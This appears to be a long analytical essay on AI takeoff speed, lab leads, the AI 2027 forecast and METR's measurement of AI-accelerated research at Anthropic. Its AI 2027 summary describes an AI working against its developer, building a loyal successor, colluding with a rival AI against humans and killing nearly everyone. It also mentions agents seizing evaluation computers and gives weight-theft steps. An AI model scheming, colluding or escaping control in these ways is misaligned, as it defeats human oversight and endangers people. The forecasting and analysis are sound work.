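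Two recent developments had changed Christiano's mind. AI systems had become very good at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and measurements at Anthropic suggested that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled within a year, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. He thought ten years of progress might happen in one. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reported that in the second lecture he asked what would happen if machine learning advanced as suddenly as mathematics just had. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention.

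Zvi found the world Christiano described remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing, but the timing matters for the 2018 test. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If a superintelligence arrived next year and soon doubled output within twelve months, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's own test. Even *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture defending the view of AI as a "normal technology", makes an exception for a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement.

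Weaker systems did come first and drew a great deal of investment, as Christiano expected. But their research ability has so far run well ahead of their effect on world output, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

Theft could also shorten a lead. Christiano now fears that a company that builds a dangerous system and delays its release will lose the system, or the methods behind it, to spies. Zvi, in his account of the interview, considers theft by a state nearly impossible to prevent if the model runs in several companies' data centres around the world, and very hard to prevent if its developer keeps it in-house. A theft could therefore erase a lead of months in a day. It would create one new rival able to run the stolen model, but it wouldn't by itself spread the capability to the world's laboratories.

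### From gradual to many

Christiano's argument implies that somebody will build a slightly worse system first, but that somebody may be the leader itself, and the second-best system in the world may be its own previous model. His definition of a slow takeoff allows for this, since it describes a continuous acceleration spread across the broader economy "or a large firm". One large firm with no serious rival could meet the definition by improving its AI smoothly for years and selling enough of its output to double the world economy in four years.

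The test can also fail in a multipolar world. If a hundred laboratories owned equally good research systems, but regulators kept most of the resulting products off the market, world output would barely change.

Gradual progress leads to many owners only if profits attract new competitors and those competitors can afford to enter. If customers spend $300 billion a year on AI, and a competitive system costs $100 billion a year to develop and run, the market can support three companies. If the cost then rises to $200 billion while spending rises to $350 billion, the market can support only one, even without a sudden breakthrough. A government might pay for a second at a loss, and imitators might find a cheaper way to build a similar system. A leader can also widen its lead without a sudden breakthrough if it uses its AI to speed up its own research before rivals can do the same.

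Drexler's services raise a similar problem about ownership. When he wrote, most AI systems did one job each, but developers now sell large models that can translate, write programs and summarise papers. Most of the services in the battery project could be the same model with different instructions. The chemists would still set the goal and each task would still be bounded, so much of his argument about control would still hold. But the model's owner could raise the price of nearly every step at once, or refuse to serve battery companies because it wanted to enter the business. A fault in the model could also affect both the service that proposes mixtures and the one that checks them.

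*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, revived the idea of distributed intelligence. It argued that human-level general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and called this the patchwork hypothesis. An agent asked for a financial report might have one agent find company filings, another extract the figures and a third do the calculations. Specialised agents are often cheaper than a top general model, so businesses have a reason to build such networks before anybody builds a single system that can do everything.

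Drexler's services do the work people assign them, whereas the agents in a patchwork can find and hire one another, and together they may do things that no owner intended. Tomašev and colleagues therefore proposed confining the agents to controlled markets with audits and reputation records. A patchwork could also become capable suddenly, even if each agent improved gradually. If a network can do every part of a research project except design the experiments, adding one agent that can design them may enable the network to do the whole project.

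If many firms own the agents, a laboratory that loses access to one can look for a replacement, and no single company controls the whole network. The network is much less open if one company owns the marketplace where agents find work, or the model that most of them run on. Christiano said in his second lecture that there could be billions of AI systems within four years, each better than the best humans at everything. We could not infer from the number of agents how many companies could switch them off. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the many AI agents that took over the computers running their evaluation all belonged to OpenAI.

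## AI 2027, a forecast that turns on a lead of a few months

In April 2025 five forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of an intelligence explosion inside one fictional American company, OpenBrain. The company's AI takes over its research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings and meant both as forecasts rather than recommendations.

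OpenBrain keeps several of its most important models to itself, but its rivals are never more than a few months behind.

### A leader with a fifth of the world's computing power

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a company invented to avoid singling out a real one. In August 2027 OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's computing power for AI. The other American companies together have 50 percent, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has 10 percent. OpenBrain pulls ahead because it trains models to be good at AI research and uses them before anyone else has them. Its initial lead of three to nine months is an assumption.

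AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier allows for the time that experiments take, but it covers only better algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power.

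| Date in the scenario | Best model inside OpenBrain | Progress multiplier | Best OpenBrain model open to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Agent-1, once rivals match its predecessor |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Agent-1 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3-mini, released in July |

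The multiplier on algorithmic progress rises much more slowly than the amount of work the AIs do. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because the company needs good judgement about what to try, and each extra programmer helps less than the last. By September OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person and thinking about 50 times as fast. It then makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, and would go faster with more computing power for experiments.

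In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI that can do all the coding in AI research arrives in March 2027, one that can do all the research in August, and superintelligence in December. The forecasters dated each step by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it by improving software alone, then shortening that estimate to account for the AI's help. The whole transition takes about a year in the scenario, but they thought it could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

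### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose one company is four months ahead of another when AI begins to multiply the speed of the leader's research by *m*. When the follower reaches the same stage four months later, the leader has made 4*m* months of ordinary progress beyond it. That is eight months of progress if *m* is 2 and 40 months if *m* is 10.

If the follower now gets the same speed-up, the leader stays 40 months of ordinary progress ahead. The follower covers that distance in four months, so the calendar lead has not changed. The result is very different if the follower gets the speed-up earlier or never gets it.

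| When the follower gets the speed-up | Gap in ordinary progress, multiplier of 2 | Gap in ordinary progress, multiplier of 10 | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader | 4 months | 4 months | Shrinks to 2 months, or to 12 days |
| On reaching the same stage | 8 months | 40 months | Stays at 4 months |
| Never (gap after one year) | 16 months | 112 months | Keeps growing |

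In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's position is closest to the middle row. In August 2027 it is two months behind OpenBrain. Its AI speeds up its algorithmic progress by a factor of 10, the multiplier OpenBrain had in June. OpenBrain's multiplier is now 25. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose steadily over those two months, it averaged 17.5, so the two-month lead equals about 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

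The advantage is smaller once we count computing power, which grows at its usual rate in the scenario. When algorithms improve 10 times as fast, AI progress as a whole is only about five times as fast, so a four-month lead equals about 20 months of progress at the usual rate.

Progress may also reach a limit. The forecasters give the example of research speeding up 100 times. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, it would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off. A leader that reached such a limit would stay there while the follower caught up, and would lose its advantage four months later.

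Such a lead therefore matters only if the leader can use it to do something lasting. In four months the leader could run a vast number of computer experiments and perhaps cripple a rival's data centres, but it could not build a chip factory or take a new drug through clinical trials.

### Kokotajlo's earlier case for a single winner

Kokotajlo had used similar arithmetic six years earlier, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), to argue that even a slow takeoff could leave one project in control. He was answering people who expected AI to spread as industry had, through trade and the theft of technology. They thought some rival would always be only slightly weaker than the leader and that coalitions would form to restrain the leader, a view they often credited to Christiano. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, also thought a slow takeoff would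 give competitors time to catch up. They expected that a company that developed a powerful AI commercially would probably license copies of it.

Kokotajlo replied that a technological lead of about 30 years has sometimes been enough for one nation to dominate others. If AI makes technology advance 10 times as fast, a lead of three years is equivalent to one of 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, less than four months is enough. The leader would have to hoard its innovations, and Kokotajlo accepted that the argument fails if leaks also become ten or more times as frequent.

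He later decided that the argument had a serious flaw. The more widely a takeoff spreads among projects, the harder it is for any of them to gain a decisive advantage. In the first row of the table above, for example, a lead of four months shrinks to 12 days if everyone speeds up together. Kokotajlo still thought a slow takeoff could produce a single winner, but that conclusion now depends heavily on how much the leader can keep secret.

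### The theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, China steals one of OpenBrain's models early in the scenario. DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in the middle of 2026, and Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance to steal a model. It could take Agent-1 immediately, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first. It waits, and in February 2027 it takes Agent-2, which OpenBrain has decided not to release. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves copy about 4 percent of the model from each of some 25 servers and have the whole file, about three terabytes, in under two hours.

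Agent-2 is only weeks old when DeepCent steals it, so the theft wipes out most of OpenBrain's lead and DeepCent briefly has nearly the best model in the world. But OpenBrain keeps improving its own copy every day and has about twice as much computing power, so the gap widens again. DeepCent is two months behind by August and three months behind by November, even though a spy has passed it the design of Agent-3.

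Russia's spies also regularly steal algorithmic secrets from American companies in the scenario, but Russia gains little from them because it has no major AI project to apply them to. OpenBrain's American competitors, which do have major projects, release models in July 2027 that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. That puts them about six months behind, further back than the Chinese company that stole Agent-2.

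### How many systems are left

The two endings diverge in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the first ending they carry on, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because his side is winning. DeepCent still has a mildly superhuman model by early 2028, and that model and Agent-5 spend the following year helping each other against the humans on both sides. In 2029 the two AIs persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1, which secretly serves the aims of the two older systems. This leaves a single system with no rival, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

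In the second ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a model whose reasoning people can read. *AI 2027* puts the new model's multiplier at 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its entire lead as a result. In November 2027, as the gap narrows, the president forces the five largest trailing American companies to close their AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power slowly puts OpenBrain back in front. By February 2028, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 200 and DeepCent has one of 150. Because the government removed OpenBrain's domestic rivals, this ending doesn't show whether OpenBrain would have outrun them.

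That July, DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China. It and OpenBrain's AI divide the resources of outer space and design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, and both countries begin installing chips that can run only AIs that comply with it. Later versions of OpenBrain's model keep advising the public under a world government that the United States effectively controls, an arrangement close to what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton.

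In both endings, two superhuman systems exist side by side for months, until they strike a deal that merges them or puts them under one authority. OpenBrain never defeats its Chinese rival while it is ahead.

*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, finds the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent implausible because one side is so much stronger. The arithmetic supports this objection. If OpenBrain's multiplier is 100 by then, DeepCent's three-month lag equals 25 years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and it isn't obvious why Agent-5 would offer anything to such a weak rival. The scenario explains that both AIs want to avoid a fight and that Agent-5 cares more about certainty than speed. If the bargaining broke down, the two systems might go to war or continue to coexist.

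### What science the leader does, and who can use it

For most of 2027, OpenBrain's AI does research on AI. In June the company uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and another 25 percent for machine-learning experiments. Nearly all the discoveries in other fields come in 2028 or later, by which time DeepCent has a superhuman model too.

Those discoveries come quickly, but physical machines and people hold them back. By the middle of 2028 in the first ending, copies of Agent-5 have been thinking at about 200 times human speed for six months, which is like a century to them. They produce new medicines every week, and the American drug regulator approves them faster than it ever has, though still very slowly by Agent-5's standards. In the second ending, OpenBrain's AI designs robots faster than anyone can make them. American factories build about a million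 cars a month, and the forecasters estimate that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. Fusion power, quantum computers and cures for many diseases arrive in 2029.

OpenBrain therefore spends the months when it has a clear lead getting better at AI research, and other scientific work is delayed until a rival has caught up or the two systems have merged. In the first ending, one system ends up doing all the science. By 2035 no people are left, and the system has covered the Earth with laboratories and particle colliders.

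For as long as humans survive, the public gets weaker models than OpenBrain has, and gets them later. Agent-3 exists in March 2027, and in July the public can use Agent-3-mini, which is less capable but costs a tenth as much to run. OpenBrain is using Agent-5 internally by November, senior American officials can talk to it in December, and the public gets access around the middle of 2028. In the second ending the wait is shorter, with a superintelligent model in April 2028 and a smaller version for everyone in May. Even close allies have little advance access. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to examine models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the British don't hear about the models it keeps in-house.

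A delay in release has the same effect as a lead. At a multiplier of 10, customers who receive a model four months late are 40 months of ordinary progress behind its owner. The model could still transform their work. A chemist with Agent-3-mini would have an assistant more capable than a typical OpenBrain employee, and could use it on questions that OpenBrain had never considered.

### What the forecasters have revised

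The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, but their median dates were later. At publication, Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could take over all the coding was already 2030. In July 2025 the group reported that changes to their forecast had pushed the median back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced a graph of expected progress because they had generated the original curve incorrectly.

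The forecasters now see a closer race, which shortens the lead in a way that a later date alone would not. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, starts from the observation that several American companies were competing for first place at the beginning of the year. In the scenario, two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, enter 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain. At a multiplier of 10, a one-month lead equals 10 months of ordinary progress, compared with 30 to 90 months for the original scenario's lead of three to nine months.

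*AI 2027 Response* had also criticised the original for being mostly a contest between OpenBrain and DeepCent, with little room for companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies have political influence, which the critique argues they would use to complicate any attempt at nationalisation. If they succeeded, OpenBrain could not absorb their computing power as it does in the second ending.

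### Whether a few months would be enough

Many people in the field have claimed that a short lead could be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Anthropic predicted in a pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The usual reasoning is that once AI does most AI research, any gap can only grow.

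The arithmetic supports only part of this. The gap in ability grows as the multiplier rises, but the lead in time grows only if something, such as a shortage of chips, keeps the follower at a slower pace. Otherwise the follower reaches the same abilities a few months after the leader.

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would allow anyone to dominate. If AI ability were numbered in levels, a state at level 30 might be able to overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think advances in AI are unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

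The timetable in *AI 2027* fits this objection quite well. In the first ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but the robot factories take until the end of 2028 to reach a million robots a month. China has been building its own factories all year, so a three-month lead in software has become a much smaller advantage in weapons.

However, an intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone else advanced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of their AI, in which case no government would dominate anyone. That is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't count against the claim that one AI system will end up doing the world's science, because an AI that had escaped human control could still advance faster than every other AI.

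Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued that individuals need AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo replied that academics or minor companies might well work out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI in 2028, but that this would be too late because OpenBrain's systems would already be far ahead and might sabotage the newcomers. His reply is convincing if the first ending's dates are roughly right. If the takeoff ran five times slower, outsiders would have years to make the same discovery.

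### Whether rivals would stand by

A rival that feared domination could try to stop the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't currently prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and that fixing this would take much longer than a few months. A state that couldn't catch up by theft might sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. Each side would hold back from building superintelligence because it expected the other to wreck the attempt.

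In *AI 2027*, sabotage mostly helps the leader. America's first cyberattacks on DeepCent fail because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Later attacks, and the precautions DeepCent must take against them, slow it by about 25 percent and then by 40. At 40 percent, research that would otherwise take DeepCent three months takes five. OpenBrain is also attacked but loses less time. Both governments also consider military force, though neither uses it. American officials ask for plans to strike Chinese data centres, while Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of America's AI chips.

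Deterrence also has to keep working as the technology changes. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let a developer do without a giant data centre, leaving no obvious building to hit. If the leading projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what was inside a building could start a war. Both sides must believe in the threat beforehand.

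Secrecy makes it harder for governments to respond to a rival's lead. China learns of the plans for Agent-4 through a spy, whom the Americans catch in August 2027. The public first hears of the model in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the New York Times. A government can't threaten a project it hasn't heard of, and if the lead is two months long, a government that finds out six weeks late has lost most of its time to respond.

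Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer enforceable international agreements, and by 2026 some of the people behind *AI 2027* were arguing for something similar. Lawfare describes "AI 2040", a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, in which the United States and China become extremely open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another of the *AI 2027* forecasters, says that development should take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The plan Axios reports calls for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries advance slowly. Under such an agreement, a four-month lead would amount to little more than four months of ordinary progress, and the follower would have years to catch up.

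## Anthropic in 2026, a measured case of AI speeding up AI research

*AI 2027* had to guess how much AI would speed up research at its fictional company. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, tried to measure the speedup at Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the evidence is secret, but METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of help from AI.

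### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

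The main evidence METR could publish is a set of test scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released.

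Those three models make a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at a model called Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 before METR added the latest models.

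The result also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, and 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged the speed-up to be about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

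All of this concerns what METR calls "well-specified tasks", which a computer or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani note METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The writer Ramez Naam had already argued in September, in the essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, that data from OpenAI and Google showed slow growth on real tasks. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

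Naam and METR could both be right, because a model can get much better at problems with checkable answers while hardly improving at choosing which problem is worth a month of a laboratory's time. But Naam wrote before METR had published anything about Anthropic's unreleased models, so his essay is weaker evidence about what AI could do inside the company by October.

### How much of it is due to AI

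METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power that goes into making a model, did not explain the change. Anthropic was using more of it, but the growth had not accelerated. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

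AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR thought something besides AI assistance had probably also contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

Its best guess was that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that means 80 percent of the extra pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplies this by about 1.7. The true multiplier may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

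Mowshowitz considers this several months ahead of the timetable in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic multiplier of 3 in January 2027 means overall AI progress at about twice the usual rate. Anthropic reached double the usual rate three months earlier. If we count only the part of the speedup due to AI, though, Anthropic was roughly on the scenario's schedule.

According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. People still ran the research and used AI as an assistant, as OpenBrain's staff do early in *AI 2027*.

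We can't check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff did not fully agree. The estimate is still worth taking seriously, because METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate and some well-informed people had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

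### The company's own measures

Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below that level. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, where its central estimate was only slightly below 2 and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In September, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

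METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold.

Anthropic has also measured how much of its model research AI has taken over. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided this research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and used Anthropic's own models to rate how far AI had automated it. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks Claude had taken over.

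Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, extrapolated the trend and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But many different curves can fit six months of growth from almost nothing, and the tasks that AI took over first may have been the easiest. The index also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go only about a third faster.

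OpenAI's figures also suggest that it uses AI heavily but that the AI still depends on people. In September OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed had needed human intervention, Help Net Security reported.

Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a typical researcher's output, if a line of code is still worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

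A company whose staff are 12 times as productive might still progress only twice as fast. Part of the difference is probably exaggeration. In a survey of AI users published in May, METR (2026) found that people thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, in a review of the company's February risk report. The rest of the difference arises because research needs chips as well as labour, so someone who writes a month's code in two days may spend the rest of the month waiting for chips.

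### When progress feeds itself

We can't tell from a doubled pace whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic was still adding staff and chips, and a good tool can double everyone's productivity once without leading to a better tool. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion requires each improvement to produce a larger one.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, express this condition as a single number, r. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort spent on it doubles, where "software" means how much useful work an AI can get out of the same chips. r plays the same role as Yudkowsky's k, but people can estimate it from data.

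Suppose a company has handed all its research to AI and can't get any more chips. All its past research adds up to 100 units, and its AIs do another 100 in the next year. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the software improves only each time the total doubles.

If r is 2, the first doubling of effort makes the software double twice, so the same chips can now do 400 units of research a year. The next doubling of effort requires 200 units, twice as many as the last, but takes only six months, and the one after that takes three months.

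If r is 0.5, the first doubling of effort yields half a doubling of software quality, making the software 1.41 times as good. The AIs now do 141 units a year, so the next 200 units take 17 months and the 400 after that take two years. The company keeps improving its AI, but each doubling of effort takes longer than the one before.

| r | First doubling of effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Software after all four |
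|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1½ months | 256 times as good |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10 months | 9 months | 8 months | 28 times as good |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 16 times as good |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 4 times as good |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, but it is not necessarily fast. At an r of 1.2, the four doublings take more than three years, and rivals could do a great deal in that time.

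Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's central estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates from Forethought (Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden), from Erdil and colleagues, and from Ho and Whitfill.

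| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1 to 4 | Several fields of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the falling cost of running language models |

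Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. The estimates from chess and computer vision may not carry over to language models, and all of them come from a period when people did most of the research.

With r at 2, the doublings take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, so infinitely many would fit into two years. Nobody expects that to happen. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the problem to the time it takes for one AI system to help build a better one. Growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least a month, progress could still be extremely fast, but it could not become infinite by any fixed date. Ord also shows that some plausible equations produce growth that eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

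### Cleverer researchers and more of them

Ord points out that many models of this kind describe AI becoming cheaper to run rather than more intelligent. In these models, a large enough number of weak researchers is equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

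Two other economists, Cunningham and Shetty, compare AI research to picking apples. AI can reach only up to a certain height, which rises as AI improves, but their model assumes that AI pickers are abundant. Cunningham, with a larger group of economists, later separated the height from the number of pickers in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). Tadepalli makes a similar distinction, in a model he can fit to past data, between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

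He finds that an intelligence explosion on fixed chips requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their share of the work almost instantly, and the pace of research depends on how fast people do the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of it would speed up research only about sixfold on his central assumptions. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. A company with 1,000 researchers, and enough chips to run AIs that do the work of another 1,000, can't get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work in total, however versatile the AIs become.

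Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50 percent success. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to better software. If long research tasks are about as common as they are in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that until then only people could do.

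With these figures, the return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, and the return on efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table. Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the runs. He warns against reading that 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the runs, which makes it the more likely obstacle.

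Efficiency is also hard to measure. One of his sources implies that AI gets about 3.2 times as efficient each year, and another implies a yearly gain of only about 9 percent. The low figure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without particular inventions and counted only the gains that are the same for models of every size.

The model has gaps that could change its answer in either direction. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, so it leaves out an explosion driven by AI choosing research directions better than people can, which is central to *AI 2027*. It also assumes that people always do some of the work.

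METR's finding fits several values of r. We would expect the pace to double between 2025 and 2026 if an explosion were beginning, but also if AI had taken over a large amount of routine coding in one year and the remaining tasks turned out to be much harder. The trend over the next year or two would be more informative, especially if the company's chip supply grew more slowly.

### Chips for experiments

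Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the automated researchers. It leaves out the chips a developer needs for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

If each experiment takes 1,000 chips for a day, a company with 100,000 chips for experiments can run 100 a day, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. The extra researchers could still help by choosing better experiments, catching mistakes before a run starts or learning the same thing from a smaller test. The dispute is over how far extra thought can replace extra chips. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu got answers ranging from not at all to quite easily, depending on how they set up the estimate.

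The work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that small experiments may be a poor substitute for large ones. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from inventions whose benefit depends on model size, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. An AI researcher that could run only small experiments might overlook such inventions or be unable to tell how valuable they were.

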